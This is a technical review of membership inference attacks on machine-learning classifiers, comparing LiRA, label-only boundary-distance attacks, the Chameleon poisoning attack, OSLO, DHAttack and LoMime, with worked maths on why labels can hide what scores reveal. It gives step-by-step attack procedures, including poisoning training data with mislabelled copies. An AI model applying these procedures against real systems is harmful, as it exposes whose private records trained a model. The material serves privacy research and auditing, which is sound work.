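In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) describe LiRA as the state of the art for an attacker who can train more than 128 shadow models. But they argue that earlier tests overstated its performance, because the target models were far more confident on their training data than a careful developer would allow, and because the testers set the threshold using the target's own members and non-members, which a real attacker can't do.

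They repeated the attack with 256 shadow models on three kinds of CIFAR-10 classifier. The first followed the original recipe. The second added stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied data augmentation and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The third combined such measures with transfer learning, which starts from a network already trained on ImageNet.

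| CIFAR-10 model | Test accuracy | Test loss ÷ training loss | Caught at 0.1% FPR | Precision if one in ten is a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% | 99.5% |
| Less overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Less overfitting, transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% | 70.8% |

For the precision column, the attacker aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001% and set the threshold using only shadow models. On the better-trained models, the threshold often missed that rate, and precision varied widely between targets, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points in the bottom row.

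An attacker could do slightly better than the table shows. When a model overfits less, the variances for individual records become hard to estimate, and a version of LiRA that pools them across records works better. It caught 3.5% and 0.8% of members on the two improved models, with precisions of 96.7% and 83.5%. Those rates are still far below the original result, and the improved models were also more accurate on new images. On CIFAR-100, the share of members caught fell from 15.8% to 3.1%, and then to 2.4% with transfer learning.

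The loss ratio tracks these changes much better than the accuracy gap. A gap attack would be right 53.2% of the time on the original model and 52.3% on the less overfitted one, based on their published training and test accuracies. LiRA's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.66 between the same two models. The developer mostly removed excess confidence, which an attacker who sees only one label per record could not have used.

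Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment twelve times, changing only the random seeds. At the strictest false positive rate, LiRA flagged 4,833 images in at least one repetition but only 367 in all twelve. This inconsistency is a problem for a developer who wants to find the vulnerable records once and protect them. It doesn't show that the flagged images were misidentified, since a record can be exposed by one trained model and not by another. The ranking of images by vulnerability was steadier, with an average correlation of 0.83 between repetitions.

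LiRA takes a lot of computation, and an attacker who can't train shadow models can only use the target model's answers. In *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding* (October 2026), Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki tested whether such an attacker gains from more queries. The idea was that a model depends more on fine detail for images it has memorised, so its confidence should drop differently when the attacker blurs them. They blurred each image in up to eight steps and recorded the probabilities at every step.

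The attacks were tested on two CIFAR-10 models trained by federated learning, in which several parties train on their own data and a server combines the results. One model was ordinary, with an accuracy gap of 5.4 percentage points, and the other was deliberately overfitted until its gap was 45.1 points. A single threshold on the unblurred image's top probability had an AUC of 0.537 on the ordinary model and 0.943 on the overfitted one. The best attack based on the loss of confidence had an AUC of 0.513 on the ordinary model and 0.735 on the overfitted one.

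None of 1,206 other scores derived from the same queries reliably beat the threshold. One did better on half of the ordinary model's data, but which score did best depended on the random seed, and the gain disappeared on the full sample. Blurring widened the average difference in confidence between members and non-members, as the theory predicted, but it also made confidence vary more from image to image, which outweighed the benefit of the wider gap.

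This is good evidence that the first answer contains most of what these queries reveal on average, but it doesn't show that a threshold can compete with LiRA, which Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki didn't run. At a false positive rate of 1%, their threshold identified only 0.9% of members on the ordinary model and 2.1% on the overfitted one. The blurring attack identified 6.5% on the overfitted model, although that figure depends on just ten non-members wrongly identified as members.

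### Do the model's weights add anything to its scores?

Scores can't reveal more than the weights that produce them, but researchers dispute whether they reveal less. Sablayrolles and colleagues proved, under an assumption about training, that an attacker needs only the loss. Given that assumption, adding one record multiplies the probability of a given set of weights by a factor involving the record's own loss, and rescales it. The other records contribute the same factors with and without the target record, so these cancel in the likelihood ratio. This leaves only the target record's loss and its usual loss under models that didn't train on it.

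That usual loss is hard to estimate, and access to the model's weights can help an attacker in practice even where the proof holds. In a small test with logistic regression, Sablayrolles and colleagues compared the target's weights with those of a model trained on other data, and checked whether they differed in the direction that training on the record would have moved them. This attack was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 54.4% for a single loss threshold.

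Suri and colleagues reject the assumption itself for models trained by stochastic gradient descent, and they derived an attack from their alternative. It suits a strong adversary, who knows every training record except the one in question. Leaving out two small terms that barely affected the results, and a factor very close to 1, the score is

ℓ / (1 + μ) − (1/λ) × [ ‖H⁻¹g‖² / n + 2 (H⁻¹G) · (H⁻¹g) ].

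Here ℓ is the record's loss and g is its gradient, the direction of weight change that raises that loss fastest. G is the gradient of the training loss on the other records, H describes the curvature of the loss, n is the number of records, and μ and λ are settings of the training algorithm.

The bracket shows whether the pulls of the other records cancel out without the target record. Training ends near a point where the pulls of all the training records cancel out. If the target record was not in the training set, the others cancel out by themselves, so G is close to zero and the bracket is positive. If the target record was in the training set, the others must be offsetting its pull, so G is close to −g/n and the bracket is negative, which raises the score. Neither term works well alone. On a version of the retail data with a small training set, the two terms separately identified 0.1%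 and 0.7% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Together they identified 16.7%, and adding the loss raised this to 19.0%.

With a larger training set from the same retail data, the attack identified 7.5% of members, compared with 1.0% for LiRA. It identified 0.9% on pictures of clothing, compared with LiRA's 0.6%, and 0.5% on a task of telling odd from even handwritten digits, where LiRA identified 0.6%.

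LiRA wasn't given the other training records, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of seeing the weights from the benefit of knowing those records. Suri and colleagues therefore gave the records to two attacks that use only the loss or probabilities. On the smaller retail set, the better of these had an AUC of 0.74, against 0.79 for the attack on the weights. But both score-based attacks used only shadow models trained *without* the target record. A strong adversary could also train models with it and compare the two groups, as LiRA does, so this test may understate what an attacker can learn from scores.

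The experiments also used very small models, the largest of which were networks with a few layers. The matrix H has a row and a column for every weight, so it is impractical to compute for a large network. An approximation kept nearly all of the attack's strength in these tests, but it is slow to run on each record. The attack is also much weaker when the attacker doesn't know the other training records. Suri and colleagues therefore offer it as a tool for auditors who have the training data, and do not claim that it is a better attack for outsiders.

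## How can labels alone reveal membership?

An attacker who receives only hard labels has no confidence score to work from. The simplest option left is the gap attack, which calls a record a member if the model classifies it correctly. It is right about the members that the model labels correctly and the non-members that the model labels wrongly. On a balanced set, where each group makes up half the records, its accuracy is therefore

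½ × training accuracy + ½ × (1 − test accuracy) = ½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2.

*XposedMIA* (2026) describes the gap attack as a widely used baseline for label-only work. Its main weakness is a high false positive rate, which equals the model's test accuracy. If a model correctly labels 100% of its training records and 94% of new ones, only 51.5% of the records the attack flags as members in a balanced set are actually members.

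Stronger label-only attacks query altered versions of the record, because repeating the original query to an ordinary classifier would return the same label.

### Queries around the record

Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected that it would take a larger change to the input to alter a member's label than a non-member's, because training moves the boundary between classes away from the training records. They tested this with shifted and rotated copies of the inputs, random noise, and direct measurements of distance to the boundary.

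For shifted copies, the attacker picks a number of pixels d and sends the original image plus every version whose horizontal and vertical shifts add up to d. This takes 4d + 1 queries, or five for a one-pixel shift. Rotation takes three queries, one for the original and one for a copy turned each way. The attacker notes which copies the model labels correctly and feeds these yes-or-no results to a small classifier, trained beforehand on results from a shadow model. On a model trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, the best settings beat the gap attack by three to four percentage points. Shifts of one or two pixels and rotations of one to eight degrees worked. Smaller changes rarely altered any label, and larger ones made the model mislabel members and non-members alike.

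Noise also works on data that can't be rotated. The attacker makes many copies of the record, adds random noise to each, and counts how often the model still gives the correct label. For yes-or-no features, such as whether a customer bought a product, the attacker flips each one with a small probability.

Boundary distance is the most direct measure of how large a change the label survives. To find it, the attacker uses a search method called HopSkipJump, which other researchers had designed for fooling classifiers with small changes to an input:

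1. Start from any input that the model puts in a different class from the target record.
2. Move along the straight line towards the record, halving the interval with each query, until the point lies almost exactly where the label changes. Ten queries locate this point to within a thousandth of the line's length.
3. Query small random changes around the point to estimate which way the boundary faces there.
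4. Step in the direction that this estimate suggests, return to the boundary with another halving search, and repeat. The distance to the record shrinks with each round.

The attacker calls the record a member if the final distance exceeds a threshold. Records that the model already mislabels get a distance of zero.

### Why distance can replace the score

In a linear model with two classes, boundary distance carries the same information as the decision score. The score of a record x is z = w · x + b, where w is a list of weights, and the boundary is the set of points where z = 0. If the attacker changes x by δ, the score changes by w · δ, so reaching the boundary requires w · δ = −z. A change of a given length moves the score most when it points along w, and it then moves the score by ‖w‖ times its own length. The shortest change that reaches the boundary therefore has length

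distance = |z| / ‖w‖.

The length ‖w‖ is the same for every record, so distance ranks the records of one class in the same order as the score. The sigmoid preserves order, so the probability gives the same ranking too. For example, if w = (3, 4), then ‖w‖ = 5. A record with a score of 4 has a probability of 0.982 and lies 0.8 from the boundary, while a record with a score of 1 has a probability of 0.731 and lies 0.2 from it.

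An attacker can also estimate the same distance indirectly, from how often the model correctly labels noisy copies of a record. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ in every feature, a correctly classified record keeps its label with probability Φ(distance / σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, the two records keep their labels 94.5% and 65.5% of the time. The attacker can estimate these rates to within about one and three percentage points, respectively, by sending 300 noisy copies of each record. The scale of the noise has to match the distances, because a record ten standard deviations from the boundary would practically never change its label.

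In deep networks, a record's distance to the boundary matches the model's confidence only approximately, partly because the boundary curves. The distance is roughly the score divided by the length of the score's gradient near the record. This length varies between records, so two records with the same score can lie at different distances. With many classes, the distance depends only on the nearest boundary, while the log-odds depend on all the other classes. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call the link between distance and confidence in deep networks a "thesis", and support it with earlier evidence that such networks are close to linear near the data.

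The measured distance can also be wrong. Xu (2023), in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, ran the usual HopSkipJump search ten times on the same images and found that it came close to the shortest distance only about half the time, depending on the class of the random starting image. Starting once from each class fixes this but multiplies the number of queries, so Xu starts from every class and drops the less promising starts after a few rounds.

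### The first comparisons with score-based attacks

Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared their attacks with an attack on the probability vector, using models without defences. Like Shokri and colleagues, they trained on small datasets, so most of the models overfitted heavily. The table gives each attack's accuracy on a balanced set.

| Data | Training records | Gap attack | Label-only attack with many queries | Probability vector |
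|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 30,000 | 83.5% | 88.0% (boundary distance) | 88.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,000 | 53.2% | 57.8% (boundary distance) | 55.7% |
| Retail purchases | 10,000 | 67.1% | 87.4% (noise) | 86.1% |
| Texas hospital stays | 10,000 | 73.9% | 80.3% (noise) | 84.0% |
| Locations visited | 1,600 | 72.1% | 89.2% (noise) | 92.6% |
| Census records | 10,000 | 58.7% | 58.7% (noise) | 59.9% |

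The noise attacks used 10,000 queries per record. The boundary attack matched the score-based attack on CIFAR-10 with about 2,500 queries per record, which would cost roughly 25 cents at a commercial service's prices. With fewer than 300 queries, adding noise worked better than the boundary attack. Combining boundary distance with shifted copies raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 89.2%, above the score-based attack. The combined attack took about 12,500 queries per record on CIFAR-10. But Choquette-Choo and colleagues didn't give a score-based attacker the same queries, and they expected that such an attacker would do about as well.

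The same caution applies to their result on models trained with shifted images. When they trained a CIFAR-10 model on copies shifted by up to five pixels, its accuracy on new images rose from 49.7% to 58.7% and its accuracy gap shrank. The attacks on boundary distance and on the probability vector became weaker, as expected, but the attack with shifted copies became stronger because the model had overfitted to the shifted copies as well as the originals, and the attacker was querying those same copies. The advantage came from the choice of queries, and an attacker who sees scores could make the same queries.

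Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, also measured boundary distance. They trained six models on each of four image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs and the faces of 19 people), varying the size of the training set. They allowed HopSkipJump 15,000 queries per image, but the results hardly changed after 2,500. Even with 131 queries, the attack had an AUC of 0.82 on the most overfitted CIFAR-10 model and 0.93 on the most overfitted CIFAR-100 model. In some cases it did better than a score-based attack that used one shadow model.

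Li and Zhang's attacker sets the threshold without any real data. It measures the boundary distances of 100 images of random pixels, which are certainly non-members, and picks a threshold from those distances. Any choice between the 30th and 80th percentiles worked about equally well. Li and Zhang also computed a guaranteed minimum for each image's boundary distance, and the average was higher for members than for non-members in 23 of their 24 models.

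A second attack, called the transfer attack, never sends the target record to the target model. The attacker asks the target model to label a separate collection of images, trains a shadow model on those labels, and computes the record's loss on the shadow model. A low loss suggests membership. On the most overfitted CIFAR-10 model, the transfer attack had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.815 for the gap attack. The shadow model had not trained on any of the target model's members, so anything it revealed about them came from the target model's labels for other images. On CIFAR-100 and the face images, where the attacker had relatively fewer images for the target model to label, the transfer attack did no better than the gap attack.

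Xu argues that balanced test sets overstate how well all these methods work. A boundary attack assigns a distance of zero to every mislabelled record, so it includes the gap attack, which accounts for much of its success on an overfitted model. On CIFAR-100 in the table, the gap attack scores 33.5 percentage points above guessing, and measuring distances adds only 4.5. The objection is weaker for the retail purchases, where noise adds 20.3 points to the gap attack's 17.1. Xu proposes testing attacks only on records that the model labels correctly, so that the gap attack scores exactly 50%, and finds that most earlier label-only attacks then separate members from non-members poorly.

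### Failure at low false positive rates

Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Chameleon*, tested whether label-only attacks can identify anyone with confidence. They gave the boundary attack an idealised search that used the model's internals to find each example's distance from the decision boundary, so a poor search can't explain the results. On CIFAR-100, the attack had a good AUC of 0.85, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it identified only 0.02% of members, fewer than the 0.1% expected from random guessing. On CIFAR-10, it identified 0.08% at the same false positive rate.

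At a false positive rate of 1%, the boundary attack identified a little over 1% of members on CIFAR-10, while LiRA, which uses scores, identified 16.2%. LiRA also uses shadow models to estimate what is normal for each image, whereas the boundary attack applies one threshold to all images. Carlini and colleagues found that a single threshold on the loss, which requires scores, also failed, identifying no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Much of the boundary attack's failure therefore comes from using a single threshold, and access to scores alone wouldn't fix it.

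Chaudhari and colleagues' attack, Chameleon, poisons the training data with copies of the target record that carry a wrong label. An attacker can do this when a developer collects data from the public or the web. Normally a correct label is weak evidence of membership, because models trained without the record usually label it correctly too. With the right number of wrong copies, a correct label becomes strong evidence, because models trained without the genuine record mislabel it, while models trained with it still tend to label it correctly.

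If an attacker adds too many poisoned copies of a record, the model mislabels the record even when the genuine one is in the training data. An earlier poisoning method added eight copies of every target record, which raised LiRA's true positive rate on CIFAR-10 from 16.2% to 91.4% at a false positive rate of 1%. When Chaudhari and colleagues combined that method with the label-only boundary attack, the attack's true positive rate fell to zero. Scores can still differ between members and non-members when the model mislabels both.

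Chameleon chooses the number separately for each record:

1. Train eight shadow models without the record and average the probability they give its true class.
2. If the average is above 0.15, add one wrongly labelled copy to the training data and train new shadow models. Repeat until it falls below 0.15.
3. Put the chosen copies into the target's training data.
4. After the developer has trained the model, query 64 shifted or flipped versions of the record and count the wrong labels. Few wrong labels suggest a member. The attacker selects versions on which the shadow models' confidence behaves as it does on the original.

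The attack needed an average of 1.4 copies per record on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100, and it lowered the model's test accuracy by less than two percentage points. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 8.3% of members on CIFAR-10 and 29.6% on CIFAR-100. At a false positive rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, the adaptive version identified 22.9% of members, while using the same number of copies for every record identified at most 8.1%.

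The full version trains up to 80 shadow models, though a version with 16 still caught 15.8%. These results apply to an attacker who can write to the training data, a much stronger position than only querying the finished model, so they don't show how much an ordinary model's labels reveal. Chaudhari and colleagues left label-only attacks at low false positive rates without poisoning as an open problem.

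### One query, or a few dozen

*OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) addresses that problem with a single query per record. The attacker sends one altered image that the target model should misclassify only if it did not train on the original, instead of measuring how far the record is from the boundary. If the model still returns the correct label, the attacker calls the record a member.

The attacker chooses the alteration using their own models, none of which has trained on the target record. They use three of these models to find pixel changes that would lower confidence in the true class, then gradually strengthen the changes and check the result on another group of the models. When that group's confidence in the true class falls below a cut-off, such as 1%, the attacker stops and sends the image to the target model. A lower cut-off means a stronger alteration and fewer non-members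 wrongly classified as members. On CIFAR-10, stopping as soon as the label changed on the attacker's models would have misclassified 30.8% of non-members, compared with 0.9% for a cut-off of 1%.

On CIFAR-100, OSLO identified 6.7% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the best earlier label-only attack in the comparison identified 0.3%. At a false positive rate of 1%, the figures were 18.9% and 2.7%. Two of the boundary attacks in the comparison used about 6,000 queries per image. The tests used 1,000 non-members per dataset, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means one non-member was wrongly identified as a member, and the results at that rate are imprecise.

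On CIFAR-10, OSLO's strictest published setting classified 5.0% of members and 0.2% of non-members as members. Its precision is therefore 96% when half the candidates are members, but 74% when one in ten is, which is below the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues require.

OSLO sends the target only one query, but the attacker must first train shadow models. Peng and colleagues trained 6 to 18 per dataset, using as much data as the target had used and from the same source, although the attacker didn't need to know the target's design. When they removed the models used to set how strongly to alter each image and changed all images equally, the attack lost its advantage. It then caught 2.3% of members with a false positive rate of 1.4% at one setting, and 0.1% with a rate of 0.1% at another. Sending up to three altered images instead of one brought no significant improvement. OSLO's success therefore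 comes from using shadow models to adjust the test to each image, since the target still returns only one label.

*Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DHAttack, which combines the same kind of adjustment with a measure of distance that needs fewer queries. DHAttack moves every image towards the same fixed point, a completely white picture, in about 30 equal steps, and counts the steps until the label changes. The older search has to find the shortest path to the boundary, and with too few queries it can rank records wrongly. In one of the paper's examples, a non-member seemed to lie farther from the boundary than a member after 500 queries, but much closer after 1,000.

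In a linear two-class model, this count would also rank records by their scores. If a record scores z and the white picture scores −c, on the other side of the boundary, the label changes after a fraction z / (z + c) of the way to the white picture, and this fraction rises with z. With c = 4, a record with a score of 4 reaches the boundary after 15 of the 30 steps, and a record with a score of 1 reaches it after 6. In deep networks, the distance to the boundary varies widely with direction, but DHAttack compares each image only with itself, always in the same direction.

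For this comparison, the attacker trains 256 shadow models without the target image and counts the steps on each. The attacker then fits a normal distribution to these counts to estimate the range expected for a non-member. If the count on the target model is higher than nearly all of this distribution, the attacker calls the image a member. This is close to the version of LiRA that uses only "out" models, with a step count in place of the log-odds.

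Li and colleagues tested the attack on three heavily overfitted CIFAR-10 models. With 30 to 50 queries per image, it identified between 1.6% and 2.9% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The older attacks identified at most 0.34%, even though some used more than 10,000 queries. One of them, YOQO, needs only one query and identified about 0.18%. It works by crafting an input that the "in" models label correctly and the "out" models don't.

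The averages differed much less. On one model, DHAttack's AUC of 0.719 was slightly below the 0.725 of a boundary attack with 6,500 queries.

When Li and colleagues replaced the 256 shadow models with one and subtracted its count, the share of members caught on one model fell from 1.56% to 0.32%. This suggests that most of the gain at low false positive rates comes from the shadow models. The fixed direction mainly saves queries. Other assumptions mattered less on the same model, where the share was 0.86% with shadow models trained on images from a different source.

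DHAttack also needs a one-off 20,000 queries, because the attacker first has the target label the images used to train the shadow models. Skipping this step lowered the share of members caught only to 1.38%. The attack works poorly on data without an obvious equivalent of a white picture. On the retail purchases it caught 0.34% of members, compared with 0.21% for the best older attack, and on news texts it caught 0.33%, compared with 0.32%. On a traffic-sign model with an accuracy gap of seven percentage points, it caught only 0.16%.

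*Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) still uses a similar attack, also with 256 shadow models, as its label-only baseline. But the published tests of OSLO and DHAttack compare them with other label-only attacks, not with a score-based attacker that has equally many shadow models, so they can't show how much an attacker loses by not seeing scores.

### Copying the model first

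In *LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), the attacker makes all its queries to the target model before testing any record. It uses the labels to build a copy of the model, then measures each record's distance from the decision boundary on the copy, which it can query without limit. The attack builds on Li and Zhang's transfer attack but needs far less data to start with, about a tenth as many records as the target's training set.

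The attacker has the target label these records and trains a first copy of the target on those labels. It then flips some of the records' features to make altered versions, and selects the ones for which the copy's predictions are most uncertain. From these it keeps a varied subset close to inputs that the copy still labels differently from the target. The target labels this subset, the attacker retrains the copy, and the cycle repeats until the query budget runs out.

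Oksuz and colleagues tested this on three datasets of yes-or-no features. Their target models were right on nearly 100% of their training records but only 51% to 66% of new ones. The last column of the table follows from those accuracies.

| Data | Queries for the copy | Copy agrees with target | Attack accuracy on the copy | Attack accuracy on the target | Gap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations visited | 10,000 | 77% | 78.3% | 88.7% | 70% |
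| Locations visited | 100,000 | 91% | 88.3% | 88.7% | 70% |
| Retail purchases | 100,000 | 73% | 68.0% | 84.9% | 67% |
| Retail purchases | 1,000,000 | 96% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 67% |
| Texas hospital stays | 100,000 | 78% | 70.9% | 81.0% | 73–74% |
| Texas hospital stays | 1,000,000 | 89% | 76.6% | 81.0% | 73–74% |

With enough queries, a copy of the target model reveals almost as much about membership as the target itself on the location and purchase data. On the hospital data, attacking a copy made with a million queries beats the gap attack by only about three percentage points, even though the gap attack needs just one query per record. Attacking this copy is also less effective than attacking the target at low false positive rates.

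Oksuz and colleagues compare their query count with the 10,000 queries per record of the early noise attacks. At that rate, a million queries would test only 100 records, or 1% of the purchase model's training set. They acknowledge that a direct attack takes fewer queries for someone interested in only a few people. The later attacks change the comparison further. The following totals are based on 2,500 queries per record for boundary distance, 30 per record plus an initial 20,000 for DHAttack, and the larger query budget for LoMime.

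| Attack | Queries to test 1 record | 100 records | 10,000 records | Models the attacker trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap attack | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | None |
| Boundary distance | 2,500 | 250,000 | 25,000,000 | None or one |
| Chameleon | 64 | 6,400 | 640,000 | 16–80 |
| OSLO | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 6–18 |
| DHAttack | 20,030 | 23,000 | 320,000 | 256 |
| LoMime | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | One copy, retrained repeatedly |

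A limit on queries would stop an early boundary attack on a large group of people but would hardly hinder OSLO. OSLO is limited instead by the supply of similar data, which is easy to find for photographs of everyday objects and much harder for hospital records. LoMime needs less of that data, but it makes so many queries that it is worthwhile only for an attacker who wants to test many people.

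## Why can the same model be exposed by its scores and look safe by its labels?

In a linear model simple enough to work through by hand, an attacker who queries each record once learns almost everything about membership from the score but nothing from the label.

### A linear model with 100 training records

The model has two classes, +1 and −1, and 10,000 features. Each record x is its class sign y times a fixed vector μ, plus standard normal noise in every feature. The vector μ has squared length 100 and the noise has squared length of about 10,000, so a record is almost entirely noise. The model trains on 100 records.

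The model's decision score is w · x, with no constant term, and its sign gives the predicted label. Multiplying each record x by its class sign y gives u = yx, which is μ plus noise for both classes, and w · u is positive whenever the predicted label is correct. All scores below use this sign convention.

A maximum-margin classifier uses the shortest w that gives every training record a score of at least 1. A record's distance from the boundary is its score divided by ‖w‖, so the shortest w also keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training record. This w is a sum of the training records with nonnegative weights, w = Σ αᵢuᵢ, and any record that scores above 1 has a weight of zero.

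The scores follow in four steps:

1. The dot product of a training record with itself is about 100 + 10,000 = 10,100. For two different records it is only about 100, because their noise is unrelated.
2. If all the records have the same weight a, each of them scores a × (10,100 + 99 × 100) = 20,000a. Setting this to 1 gives a = 1/20,000.
3. A new record has a dot product of about 100 with each of the 100 training records, so it scores about 10,000 / 20,000 = 0.5.
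4. The noise in a new record gives its score a standard deviation of ‖w‖. Since every training record scores 1, ‖w‖² is the sum of the weights, 100 / 20,000 = 0.005, and the standard deviation is 0.07.

The dot products vary at random, so equal weights would spread the training scores slightly around 1. The exact solution removes that spread by adjusting each weight, typically by about 14%. All the weights stay well above zero, so every training record scores exactly 1.

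About half of a member's score comes from the record's dot product with itself, and the rest from its resemblance to the other 99 records. A new record gets only the half that comes from resemblance.

### One model, several outputs

The table shows the output for a typical member and a typical non-member, and the attacker's accuracy on a balanced set. Each probability is for the predicted class.

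| What the attacker receives | Member | Non-member | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Correct | Correct | 50% |
| Score | 1 | 0.50 ± 0.07 | 99.99% |
| Sigmoid of the score, four decimals | 0.7311 | 0.62 ± 0.02 | 99.99% |
| Sigmoid of 100 × the score, four decimals | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 50% |
| Distance to the boundary, from many labels | 14.1 | 7.1 ± 1 | 99.99% |

A new record's score is on average seven standard deviations above zero, so the model mislabels only about one new record in a trillion. Training and test accuracy are equal, so the gap attack does no better than random guessing.

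With scores, the attacker can flag any record that scores above 0.75 as a member. This catches every member and wrongly flags about one non-member in 5,000. Even if only one candidate in ten is a member, 99.8% of the flagged records are members.

Multiplying w by 100 leaves the labels unchanged, but members now score 100 and non-members about 50, with a standard deviation of 7. The sigmoid turns any score above 9.9 into a probability that rounds to 1.0000, and fewer than one non-member in 100 million scores below that. In exact arithmetic, an attacker could undo both the multiplication and the sigmoid, so the attacker loses information only because precision is limited. Even without rounding to four decimals, 64-bit arithmetic would give a probability of exactly 1 for all members and 97% of non-members.

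The other class's probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for a member and 2 × 10⁻²² for a typical non-member, so it still separates the groups if the provider computes it directly and returns it unrounded. If the provider instead subtracts the large probability from 1, the result is usually 0.

Label queries also avoid the rounding. An attacker who searches for the smallest change that alters a record's label finds a distance of 1 / 0.0707 = 14.1 for members and about 7.1 for non-members. Multiplying w by 100 multiplies both the score and ‖w‖ by 100, so these distances don't change. Li and Zhang also found larger distances for members in image classifiers.

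The attacker can move every record in a straight line towards the same point, as in DHAttack, without finding the shortest path to a different label. If that point is a non-member of the other class, the label changes about two-thirds of the way along for a member and about halfway for a typical non-member. The model therefore looks safe only to an attacker who asks for just the label of the original record.

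### The same effect in two-layer neural networks

Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran (2024), in *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for networks that compute

Φ(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ · x + bⱼ).

Each term in the sum corresponds to one hidden neuron. The sign of Φ(x) is the predicted class. The network labels every training record correctly, and the margin m is the smallest absolute score among those records.

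The theorem makes one assumption about training and one about data. The first is that the network has reached a stationary point of a maximum-margin problem, up to a change of scale. In support of this, Lyu and Li, and separately Ji and Telgarsky, showed that gradient descent on the logistic loss, with infinitely small steps, approaches such a point in direction once the average loss is below 1/n, where n is the number of training records. At such a point the parameters have the same structure as w in the linear model. They are a weighted sum with one term per training record (here the gradient of its score), and a record that scores above the margin has a weight of zero.

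The data assumption is that records are nearly orthogonal. For any two records, n times their dot product must be small compared with the number of dimensions d, and each record's squared length must be at least proportional to d. For points spread evenly over a sphere, both conditions hold if n grows more slowly than √d / log d.

Let δ be the largest absolute dot product between two different records, including the one under test, and let Δ be the smallest squared length of a training record. Then:

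- with probability at least 1 − 2τ, every training record has |Φ(x)| = m
- with probability at least 1 − 4τ, a fresh record has |Φ(x)| of at most a constant times m × nδ/Δ.

Here τ bounds how often the data break the orthogonality conditions, and it tends to zero in the paper's examples. The ratio nδ/Δ also tends to zero as d grows, so fresh records score far below the margin.

Smorodinsky and colleagues prove this by writing the score of x as a weighted combination of its dot products with the training records. If x is a member, one of those dot products is its own squared length, which is large. Many small dot products could still add up and outweigh it, so they use the conditions at the stationary point to show that no training record's weight can be large enough for that. The other records therefore can't lift a member to the margin alone, so its own weight must be positive. Only records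 exactly on the margin have positive weights, so the member must lie there. The same limit on the weights keeps a fresh record's score small.

The linear example lies just outside this regime because n times a typical dot product is 100 × 100, as large as a record's squared length. New records therefore still reach half the margin. With a million dimensions and a mean of squared length 1,000, new records would score about 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.01, but the model would still label practically all of them correctly.

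The theorem doesn't by itself imply that labels look safe, because it holds for any labelling, even a random one, and the gap attack would work well with random labels. But Smorodinsky and colleagues point to settings that satisfy their data assumption and where others have proved that trained networks classify new records accurately. One of these settings has two opposite clusters, as in the linear example.

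### Finding the margin

The attack needs the model's scores but not its weights. The attacker checks whether a record's absolute score is close to m or below m/2. If m is unknown, the attacker can estimate it by training similar models. Alternatively, if the attacker has a few candidates and knows that at least one is a member, the highest absolute score among them is m with high probability.

A rough range for the margin m can also be enough. A very small margin means training stopped too early, while the loss was still high. A very large margin is hard to reach because the gradient of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, and training practically stops.

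For the same reason, ordinary training would probably not produce the margin of 100 in the saturated version of the linear model. But with coarser rounding, a much smaller margin is enough to hide the difference. With a margin of 15 and probabilities rounded to two decimals, all members and about 98% of non-members would get a probability of 1.00.

### Experiments beyond the theorem

Smorodinsky and colleagues also trained networks with 10,000 hidden neurons on 20 records drawn from two overlapping clusters, then tested them on 5,000 new records. The theory requires at least about 400 dimensions for 20 records, but nearly all new records scored below the margin with 100 dimensions, and about 80% did with 20 dimensions. The share of training records within 10% of the margin rose with the number of dimensions.

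The pattern also appeared on images of handwritten digits, resized to vary the dimension, and in a convolutional network. It appeared before training fully converged. In a test with 500 dimensions, the share of new records at or above the margin fell close to zero after relatively few passes through the data.

These simulations are weaker evidence that labels can look safe while scores expose the model. The paper reports a test accuracy of at least 85% throughout, but the centres of the two clusters are only two standard deviations apart. If each cluster is one class, no classifier can average more than 84.1% accuracy on new records, so either the accuracy figure or the description of the data must be wrong.

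### When records resemble each other

If a new record closely resembles a training record, the network gives both similar scores. Smorodinsky and colleagues therefore expect any attack on scores to need some separation between records.

The linear model shows how the attack can mistake a new record for a member. A member scores an extra 0.5 because its own noise is in the training data. If a new record's noise has a correlation of ρ with the noise of one member of the same class, as two photographs of the same person might, the new record gets a fraction ρ of that extra 0.5 and scores about 0.5 + 0.5ρ. With ρ = 0.8 it scores about 0.9, so the 0.75 threshold wrongly flags it as a member. The attacker has the wrong record but has still learned that a very similar one was in the training data, which may be sensitive.

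Adding training records also weakens the effect, because records of the same class share μ. With 1,000 training records instead of 100 and everything else unchanged, new records score about 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.10. About a fifth of new records and about a fifth of members score above 1.

### Members that sit exactly on the margin

With 1,000 records, a test that treats a higher score as stronger evidence of membership fails at the highest scores, where it should be most reliable. Comparing the classifiers trained with and without one particular record shows why.

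If the classifier trained without the record gives it a score of 1 or more, adding the record doesn't change w, because the shortest w already meets the new requirement. If the score is below 1, w has to change, and the shortest w that meets the requirement gives the record a score of exactly 1. A member's score is therefore the larger of 1 and the score it would have received as a non-member.

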